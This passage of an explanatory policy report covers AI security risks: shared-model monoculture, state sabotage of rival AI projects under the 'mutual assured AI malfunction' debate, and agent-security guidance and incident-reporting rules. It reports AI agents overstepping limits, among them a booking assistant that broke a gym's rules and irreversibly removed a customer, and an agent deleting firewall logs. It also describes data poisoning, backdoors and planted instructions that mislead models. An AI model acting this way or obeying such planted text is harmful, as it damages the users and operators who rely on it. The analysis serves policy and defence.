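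The formula also gives only an average. If the same flaw works on either all 250 systems or none, the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of losing $500,000 and a 20 per cent chance of making $2 million. A small gang might not be able to afford that bet, but a state or a large criminal group could take it several times.

### One hundred operators

If 100 water companies each run a different control system, and each has an independent 1 per cent risk of failure per year, an average of one company fails each year. If all 100 instead depend on one component, which has a 1 per cent risk of failing each year and would stop them all, the average is still one company per year, and each company's own risk is still 1 per cent.

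| | Independent systems | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of more than five failures in a year | 0.05% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail in the same year | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

If the region has enough engineers and water tankers to help five companies, independent failures would exceed that capacity about once in 1,900 years. A failure of the shared component would exceed it once in 100 years, and the region would then have to help all 100 companies at once. A company that considers only its own risk has no reason to avoid the shared component. The government or the public usually has to cope with the combined failures.

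This comparison holds the risk fixed at 1 per cent, as it might be for accidents. But attackers choose their targets, and a component that gives access to 100 companies is worth more effort than one that gives access to a single company. The shared component therefore needs better protection to keep its risk at 1 per cent. Its supplier can also afford more protection, because 100 customers share the cost.

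### Monoculture

Farmers who plant a single crop variety can lose the whole harvest to one disease. In the early 2000s, security researchers applied this idea to software, because most desktop computers ran Microsoft Windows and a single worm could infect a large share of them. ARI notes that NIST now warns of an "algorithmic monoculture" in AI, in which many important decisions rely on the same model and so become more prone to correlated failure.

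Kleinberg and Raghavan developed the theory for algorithms in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result, if every employer ranks applicants with the same program, everyone together can end up worse off because the employers all make the same mistakes. This can happen even if the program is better than any alternative each employer has. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Bommasani and colleagues later measured how often separate systems, especially those that share a component, reject the same people.

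These results concern hiring and similar decisions, where nobody is trying to cause the mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and argue that a quick analogy with agriculture should not settle the matter. Their criticism is fair for hiring, but the analogy fits cyberattacks better. A plant disease spreads through a field because the plants share a weakness, and an attacker can reuse a method on every system that shares one.

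Using different models would reduce this risk, though perhaps by less than one would expect from the number of models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so a company can choose a different model without losing accuracy. But an attack developed on one model often works on another trained on similar data, and ARI notes that the leading models' training data overlap substantially.

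Monoculture can also occur inside one company. If agents that check one another's work all run on the same model, a single malicious prompt could mislead them all. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that their agreement would look like confirmation. A company that added a second agent as a safeguard could be more confident in a wrong answer than before.

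### Patches and large suppliers

A central supplier has an advantage over 100 companies that each maintain their own system, because it can repair a flaw for every customer at once. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of breaches, reports that companies take a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully and had patched only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can install a patch without waiting for its customers.

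Central patching shortens the time that customers are exposed, but an attacker can still hit all of them before the supplier learns of the flaw. It also relies on a channel through which the supplier can change every customer's software. An attacker can take over that channel, as happened in the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, when the official release process published malware as version 1.107.0.

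Large suppliers probably defend themselves better than most of their customers could, because they can afford specialists that a small hospital or water company cannot. ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that 30 per cent of breaches in IBM's study involved data on an organisation's own premises, more than for any other location. Those breaches cost $4.56 million on average, compared with $5.38 million for breaches in the public cloud. We cannot tell from these figures which location is safer without knowing how much data each holds, but they are consistent with the example of the 100 water companies, in which sharing a component makes failures rarer but larger.

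Suppliers are also a common route for attackers. Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), after a 60 per cent rise. Most of those suppliers are much smaller than Microsoft or Anthropic, so the figure is better evidence about dependence on suppliers in general than about dependence on the largest AI companies.

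### Cheaper ways in

Attackers have little reason to study a model if a stolen password is enough. Stolen credentials used to be the usual way in, but Verizon found that exploited software flaws started 31 per cent of breaches in 2025, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the 19 years of its study. Stolen credentials started 13 per cent, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*.

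Stolen passwords are still useful to attackers after the first step of a break-in. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* notes that attackers used stolen credentials in 39 per cent of break-ins to company systems, and software flaws in the same share. SpyCloud sells protection against stolen credentials, but the figures are Verizon's. IBM's data put phishing first, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. The studies classify breaches differently, but none of these methods requires misleading an AI model.

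This is a good argument that most attackers will not bother with evasion or data poisoning soon, but a weaker one that AI adds little to their gains. Stealing passwords is an old method, but v in the attacker's sum has grown because a stolen password can now give access to an agent with broad permissions, or let the thief run expensive models at the owner's expense.

### AI that finds and fixes flaws

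Defenders also benefit from AI. According to IBM, breaches cost organisations $1.93 million less on average if they used AI and automation in security, although these organisations may also have had larger security budgets. Flynn (2026) told the US Senate, on behalf of a technology industry association, that the latest models can find and repair software flaws "at an extraordinary scale and speed". Mintz's *AI* (2026) reports that the US government has set up a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE to use AI in this way for critical infrastructure.

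If AI lets suppliers remove most of the bugs in the software around their models, attackers would lose the routes they have used most, which could more than offset the new entry points AI creates. But only 18 per cent of organisations in IBM's study had AI agents looking for vulnerabilities, while 50 per cent had agents hunting for or responding to attacks.

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if somebody installs the fixes. Verizon reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours, which makes a median of 43 days to install a fix much more dangerous. Google has identified criminals with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes they developed the exploit with AI. A software patch does not remove a weakness that a model learned in training, such as a tendency to follow instructions in an email.

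### Few grave incidents

There might have been more public disasters by now if AI had made attacks much more profitable. The attacks IBM counted were real but not spectacular, and those involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, against $4.70 million for the others, according to Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*.

Victims often have no duty to publish what happened, and some do not know that anything did. In IBM's 2025 study, 8 per cent of organisations could not say whether anyone had compromised their AI. But a lack of reports is also poor evidence of hidden disasters, because a long failure at a hospital or a power company would be hard to conceal. A few leaked emails or a biased summary might never come to light. The public record is therefore probably fairly complete for large disruptions but very incomplete for quiet thefts.

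It is also weak evidence about rare events. In the example with one shared component, a government that watched for ten years would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Agents have been in widespread use for much less than ten years.

### Criminals and states

Criminals usually need to turn access into money, so the attacker's sum describes them fairly well. They prefer things they can sell or use immediately, such as passwords, customer records and access to models, and they can leave a well-defended company for an easier one. Shutting down 100 water companies at once might even hurt a criminal group, because it would attract far more attention from police and intelligence agencies than 100 separate ransoms.

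A state can value an attack for reasons other than money. If it considers entering a single system worth $100 million, it may spend $10 million on a 20 per cent chance of success, for an expected net gain of $10 million. Diversity among systems gives little protection against an attacker that needs to enter only one. Some states also want the technology itself. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which names five China-linked groups that target AI training data and research at technology firms.

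In a conflict, a state might want the simultaneous failure that a criminal might avoid. ARI expects states to choose targets by the consequences of an attack, its ease and its risk of escalation. In a war at sea, for example, ARI expects an adversary to attack the AI systems that support ports, logistics and troop movements. A short disruption at the right moment might be enough, and it would not have to make money.

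States also have reasons for restraint. A component shared by 100 US companies may also serve neutral countries or the attacker's own firms, so an attack on it could spread further than the attacker intended. A state can avoid some of that risk by attacking a particular building instead. In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and its state media called them part of "the enemy's technological infrastructure".

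Criminal and state attackers overlap, since some states steal money and some criminals work for states. A defender often can't tell from the first intrusion which kind of attacker it faces. Making attacks more expensive and giving AI systems fewer valuable permissions should deter many criminals, but an operator facing a state also needs a way to keep working after an attack succeeds.

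## Sabotage of rival states' AI as a strategy

A state might sabotage a rival's AI to get past the rival's cyber defences, or to stop it from building a system powerful enough to dominate other countries. Researchers disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would make conflict more or less likely. Few cases are publicly known, but covert sabotage of an AI project could easily pass for a technical fault.

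### When defence looks like attack

Hoffman (2021), in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, describes what he calls a possible worst case. He assumes that states will rely on learned models to detect and repel intruders, and that these models will still have the kinds of flaws researchers have already found. He does not estimate how likely this is.

To fool such a model reliably, an attacker has to know how it works. Skylight's researchers could take Cylance's antivirus product apart in private, but a state may run its defensive model only inside the networks it protects, where repeated probing could give the attacker away. Hoffman therefore expects attackers to break in while the rival is still developing the model, and either copy it or corrupt its training. He cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with 1 per cent of a malware detector's training data. The detector then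 let through 97 per cent of the malicious files that carried a marker the researchers had chosen.

Defenders also have a reason to break into a rival's networks. Retraining a model to resist one deception can leave it open to another, so a state cannot prepare for every attack. It could instead find out which attack the rival is preparing and protect its own systems against that one.

This creates a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Suppose country A enters country B's network solely to learn what malware B has. B discovers the intrusion but can't tell whether A also copied B's defensive model and found a way to beat it. B may break into A's networks to find out, and A then has the same worry about B.

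Sabotage is most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose state B discovers an intrusion by state A and sees a 10 per cent chance that it is preparation for an attack that would inflict a loss of 100. B could prevent the attack by striking first, with a loss of 15. Waiting has an expected loss of 10, so B waits. If B then learns that the intruder reached its model's training data and raises its estimate to 20 per cent, the expected loss from waiting rises to 20 and striking first looks better, even if A never planned an attack. A may also feel rushed, because a method tailored to B's model could stop working the next time B retrains it.

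Hoffman acknowledges that states have rarely responded forcefully to cyber operations. He adds that if attacks on unfamiliar models take a long time to prepare, states cannot use them for quick retaliation, which might calm a crisis. More robust models would reduce defenders' need to spy on attackers, but would also give attackers more reason to sabotage the models during development.

If models stay easy to fool, attackers won't need to break in early. Gaslight's messages, for instance, required no access to a model. But a well-protected military model might be much harder to fool.

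### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, argue that sabotage could be a source of stability. They expect states to fear a rival's *superintelligence*, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. States would therefore try to disable a rival's project before it was finished, and a state that expected this might decide not to race.

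The three call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a nuclear attack would have brought devastating retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

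States would move up an *escalation ladder*, a series of increasingly severe steps that gives the other side chances to back down. They would begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then covertly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks. They could then physically attack data centres and power supplies, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists the assassination of leading researchers and a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the United States.

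### Delaying a project or stopping it

A saboteur could corrupt the data, the code or the calculations in a training run. David Abecassis doubts that this would achieve much. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, he points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a copy saved before the damage. If they save a copy every day and notice the problem after ten days, they lose about ten days of work. Sabotage too slight to notice might last for the whole run, but it would probably do little to reduce the model's capability.

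A backdoor, by contrast, need not lower a model's performance. Delaney suggests that China could plant one in an American model, or claim to have done so. The United States might then not trust the model with military tasks, which would take away much of its strategic value without delaying its development.

Attacks may not reach enough of a rival's hardware. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have. A developer may use several types of computer in buildings run by different companies, and staff could cut the power before malware reached them all. Missiles have a similar problem. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual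 sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a country could rebuild destroyed data centres, put new ones underground or spread training across many sites.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the data centres used for leading models are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would take time and money a state needs for the race. This is a good answer for the next few years, because a state that had to scatter its computers would probably progress more slowly even if nobody attacked them. They also say that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would not require damaging a data centre.

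Sabotage may only be able to delay a rival's AI projects. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. One defence of MAIM, posted as a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, is that the gap between the two countries matters more than how advanced either one's AI is. A six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, though not a three-year one. By this reasoning, stealing the leader's weights also counts as sabotage because it closes the gap. But if both sides slow each other equally, the gap does not shrink.

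The prospect of delay may also be too weak to deter a state that expects to gain enormously from AI. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 and spends 1 on its AI programme. If it risks losing only the programme, racing is worthwhile on average unless sabotage succeeds more than 99 per cent of the time. If racing also provokes wider attacks that do 50 in damage, whether or not the programme survives, that threshold falls to 49 per cent. Abecassis expects that MAIM would have to rely on these wider attacks, which he considers much more dangerous than sabotage alone. He adds that cautious leaders might give up even when racing is worthwhile on average.

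Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised the related objection that a state threatened with sabotage has little reason to halt its programme, because halting would lose it the programme just as surely. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that the threat is useful even if the state keeps going. Rivals could reserve their most severe sabotage for the riskiest methods, which would give the state a reason to choose safer ones.

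### Where to draw the line

Deterrence also requires both sides to know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect rapid progress from that point, so even a small lead could become decisive.

Critics doubt that a rival could tell when a developer had crossed this line. A company might automate 60 per cent of its research one year and 80 per cent the next, with no single step that seemed to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that even developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and that those abilities can grow considerably after the main training. The last stage might also pass too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it lasts months to years, which would leave time.

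Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line can be vague. US generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. The comparison only partly works because a national blackout would be obvious, while a rival would have to discover automated research inside a company. Hendrycks and Khoja say mild sabotage could serve as a warning if talks failed to make the limits clear. This would work only if the victim recognised the sabotage and understood what it was meant to stop.

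Inspections would help states see inside rivals' AI projects, and MAIM's supporters hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs to see inside a rival's project before it can credibly threaten to attack at the right moment. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage, which they say is easy because most AI companies have lax security.

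Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, makes weak security useful. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, advises against protecting AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might not want US companies to reach RAND's fifth security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states. If the companies stay below that level, any state with similar abilities could steal or corrupt their models.

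### Pressure to strike first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to explain why nuclear deterrence can be stable. A state considering a first strike should be indifferent when victory is worth

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Here I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from nuclear retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1, D is 1,000 and π is 10 per cent, victory would have to be worth more than 9,000 to justify the strike. If π is 90 per cent, that threshold falls to about 112. Weapons that can survive a first strike keep π low, so both sides can wait.

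The paper argues that a race to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, has no equivalent protection. The argument depends on the assumption that the winner could dominate the loser completely, which would leave the loser unable to retaliate and make waiting dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that the winner would also have to make nuclear retaliation tolerable, which requires several demanding technical conditions. It adds that rivals might still fear domination enough to start a war.

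Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned that states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr says MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the pressure to strike, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. The danger would exist without their proposal, but their answer relies on the agreements working, and a state that merely announced it would attack ambiguous projects could make a rival more nervous.

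A state that sabotages a rival's AI also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to nuclear retaliation. Cyber threats are also difficult to use because a state that reveals a cyber weapon helps its rival fix the flaw the weapon exploits, as Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The End of the Gray Zone?*. They quote the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy, which said that cyber capabilities held in reserve "render little deterrent effect on their own", but Bahrami, Chang and colleagues expect AI to make such weapons more powerful.

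Even successful sabotage would not bring stability unless the attacker then showed restraint. Delaney expects that if China disabled American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would escalate. A state that backs down needs some assurance that its rival will slow down too.

Delaney gives three estimates, all personal judgements: a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. He describes their product, about 25 per cent, as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he defines the second step as attacks that cause a six-month delay by themselves, so on his figures the chance of the delay is 42 per cent, and 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

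### Vulnerability or resilience

RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and protect their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons.

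The disagreement is mostly about how suddenly AI would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects many small advances at different times in different fields, so no single moment would justify a war. If he is right, resilience is a much safer policy. If one country could pull far ahead within months, its rivals might still want to stop it, and better protection would leave them fewer mild ways to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend on missile threats alone.

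*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on whether, when and how to block a Chinese AGI project. It also recommends preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, makes the proposed exercise sound more like a call for bombing. CNAS also reports that the US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which could help them explain their red lines.

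### What states are known to have done

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, there had as yet been no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Mazarr later wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 show that a state will physically attack computing infrastructure, but Iran's stated aim was much broader than stopping superintelligence.

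US agencies came close to endorsing one form of sabotage in September 2026, when they advised American companies to alter the answers they give to users they suspect of copying their models. The altered answers affect only those who train on them, unlike a break-in at a Chinese laboratory.

An older allegation of corrupting a rival's detectors involves a company rather than a state. Hoffman recalls that in 2015 the Russian security firm Kaspersky was accused of uploading fake malware samples to VirusTotal so that competitors' products would flag harmless files. Kaspersky denied the accusation.

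A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that states have not sabotaged each other's AI projects. Training runs also fail because of ordinary bugs and broken hardware, so a developer might never suspect sabotage, and one that found proof might keep it secret. A government could also mistake an accidental fault for sabotage and, in a crisis, blame a rival for it.

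## How governments have changed their defences

Governments have mostly responded to attacks on AI with advice and voluntary commitments. Some binding rules have not taken effect, and incident-reporting rules are better suited to break-ins than to emails that mislead a model.

### Advice on AI agents

CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), on 1 May 2026. Six agencies wrote it, all from the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The guidance is voluntary, like the December 2025 principles for industrial plants. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a hypothetical example.

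| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its credentials | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An intruder moves from a customer-support agent to those handling billing and refunds |
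| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way or obeys a malicious request | An agent that installs updates also deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
| Structural | Errors and planted instructions spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents accept one another's invented results and pick a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused a wrong action | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment and leave fragmented logs |

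The procurement example shows how several small mistakes can combine. A company lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs look normal because they attribute every action to a trusted agent.

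This is another confused deputy. The company could have interrupted the attack by letting the agent read contracts but not change them, checking its permissions at every request, issuing keys that expired when each job was done, or requiring a person to approve payments. The agencies add that the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an attacker could skip the check if the agent made that decision.

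The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Until standards and tests mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A company can estimate the trade-off between reversibility and efficiency. Suppose an attacker steals $20,000 a day and the company notices after seven days. If payments leave immediately, the company loses $140,000. If it holds every payment for two days, it can cancel the last two days' payments and loses $100,000. A seven-day hold would save all the money but delay every payment to honest suppliers by a week.

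An agent can also take an irreversible action when no attacker is involved. In August 2026, an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) cited the case as an example of the behaviour risks in its guidance.

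The agencies' main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks. The procurement company had already gone against this before the attack by letting an agent approve payments. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice on controlling high-stakes actions, which they presumably include because they expect organisations to use agents for such actions anyway. They also suggest having agents check one another's output, which helps much less if all the agents run on the same model.

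Their advice to treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity is better supported, since the thefts from Drift's and LiteLLM's users began with stolen credentials. But the guidance mainly covers agents built on language models. It offers little to a carmaker whose cameras miss a stop sign or to a developer trying to keep a foreign state from stealing its model weights.

### Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

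US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The president can recognise a group of such systems as a sector, as previous presidents have done with energy and water. In an August 2026 report, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that AI should become a sector too. Its proposed sector would include model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers.

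ARI applies a four-part test that CISA proposed in 2021. A sector qualifies if its systems share a common function, its disruption would be debilitating, existing rules do not adequately manage its risks, and it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings. ARI argues that AI qualifies because government, finance and energy increasingly depend on it, a few companies supply most of the models, and no agency has authority over the risks they share.

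Designating AI as critical infrastructure would give it a lead federal agency to coordinate with companies and work on security standards. The government would include AI in its national risk plan, which it updates every two years, and identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with companies. ARI also wants Congress to have CISA inspect data centres and develop enforceable standards, which suggests that designation alone would require little of companies.

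In 2024, the Biden administration declined to add two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. ARI argues that AI differs from both because regulators already oversaw the main uses of space, whereas nobody oversees AI as a whole, and because AI has unusual weaknesses such as data poisoning and the theft of model weights.

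The objection about space applies to AI more than ARI acknowledges. ARI cites banks, power companies and hospitals that have built AI into their work, but each already belongs to a sector with its own lead agency. A bank's regulator may understand a flawed fraud detector better than a new AI agency would. The new agency would be more useful if banks, hospitals and power companies all used the same flawed model, because no single existing regulator would see all the damage.

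Some of ARI's unusual weaknesses are also stronger reasons for designation than others. The legal definition concerns the loss of a system, but a developer whose model has been copied can still run it. Copying may harm national security in other ways, but it does not stop a hospital's AI assistant from working. The best argument for designation is therefore that many essential services could depend on the same few models. That argument will get stronger if those services lose the ability to work without them.

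Better coordination also depends on companies' willingness to share what they know. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November for another ten-year renewal of the US law on sharing threat information. Congress could renew it without deciding whether AI is a sector of its own.

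### Does a misled model count as a cyber incident?

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it takes effect only when CISA issues a detailed rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

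The rule would require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It would cover about 315,000 businesses, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Proposes Sweeping Cyber Incident Reporting for U.S. Companies*. Most are companies in critical sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, though King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* notes that some small ones would also have to report. A large AI developer might already be covered as part of the information technology sector. If so, designating AI as a critical sector would not change its duty to report.

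CISA has not published the final text, and the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how far it differs from the proposal. In the 2024 proposal, CISA would require a report if an incident had at least one of four effects:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in an information system or network;
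2. a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations;
3. a disruption of business or industrial operations, or of the delivery of goods or services;
4. unauthorised access through a compromised cloud company, other outside provider or supply chain.

For the first three, the attacker's method does not matter, so an attack on a model could qualify even if nobody broke into a network. But the harm must actually have happened. The table applies the proposal to attacks like those in earlier sections, assuming the victim is a company the rule covers, though real answers would depend on the details.

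| Event | Would the company have to report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A planted email makes an assistant send out thousands of patient records | Probably | A large unauthorised transfer of sensitive data |
| A filter blocks the same email | No | No actual harm |
| False readings make an AI controller push voltages far out of range | Probably | A serious effect on operations |
| A planted sentence puts one urgent referral in the routine pile | Unclear | The output is wrong, but the effect may be too small or may go unnoticed |
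| A company finds an unused backdoor in a downloaded model | Probably not | No harm yet, and the backdoor may not give anyone access |
| A rival distils a model through ordinary accounts | Probably not | The service keeps working and nobody breaks into it |

The proposal would therefore cover many attacks that manipulate a model if the damage is large and visible, but it could miss a flaw that does a little damage in many places. Suppose a planted text misleads the same model in 100 hospitals, and each hospital puts five patients in the wrong order. If no hospital considers its five errors substantial, CISA receives no reports, even though the attack has affected 500 patients.

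CISA foresaw this problem for supply-chain attacks. The fourth test has no minimum level of harm because a compromised supplier can cause serious national damage even if the effect on each customer is minor. But that test requires unauthorised access, and bad advice from a shared model doesn't give anyone access. It would have to meet one of the first three tests, which do set a minimum level of harm.

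The model's supplier might not have to report either. Under the proposal, it must report only if the rule covers it and it suffers a serious effect itself, which can include disruption to its business caused by harm to its customers. If the supplier did not report, CISA would have to connect the hospitals' separate reports. CISA's new reporting form, introduced in November, may make this easier because it describes attackers' behaviour in the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Mascellino's article does not mention any questions about AI on the form. Organisations use the form to say whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and a hospital that had received a misleading referral letter might not know which to choose.

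CISA would also require a report only if the company reasonably believed that someone might have acted unlawfully, though the company would not have to be certain of the cause. A grid operator that blamed a tampered forecast on the weather would not suspect this, so the 72-hour reporting period would not start.

The EU's reporting tests are broader. Its NIS2 directive, a 2022 law that member states apply through their own legislation, requires organisations classed as essential or important to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. An incident can be significant if it could cause severe disruption, even if it has not yet. A power company that found a backdoor in its control system might therefore have to report it in the EU but not under the US proposal. However, the directive still defines an incident as something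 that compromises data or services, so it is unclear whether it covers a system that works normally but gives bad advice.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that lead to death, serious injury or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers generally have 15 days to report, with shorter limits for deaths and infrastructure disruption. The duty depends on the harm, so a provider would have to report a fatal error whether an attacker or an ordinary fault had caused it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and small thefts of data or slightly biased summaries would rarely be serious enough to report.

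### Voluntary commitments and binding duties

Governments differ more over what AI companies must do before an attack than over what they must report afterwards. The United States has relied on a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) named six companies that had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The EU has instead put security duties into law.

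| Measure | What it asks for | Of whom | Status | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 | Other developers, and organisations that use the models |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against data poisoning, evasion and other attacks | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding, with a delayed start | Most office assistants, and military systems |
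| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adequate security for a model and its hardware | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Weaknesses that customers add when they build on a model |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Security from a system's design to its disposal | Developers, operators and others who handle AI systems | Voluntary | Anyone who chooses not to follow them |

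Under the accord, companies must hire auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check. The accord can still move faster than legislation. CIRCIA, for example, still has no final rule more than four years after Congress passed it. But the accord covers companies that already have strong commercial reasons to protect their models, and it places no duty on a hospital that gives an AI assistant too many permissions.

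Article 15 is more specific about attacks than any other measure in the table. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in power and water supply. The hospital's assistant would probably also qualify, because it helps decide how urgently patients need care.

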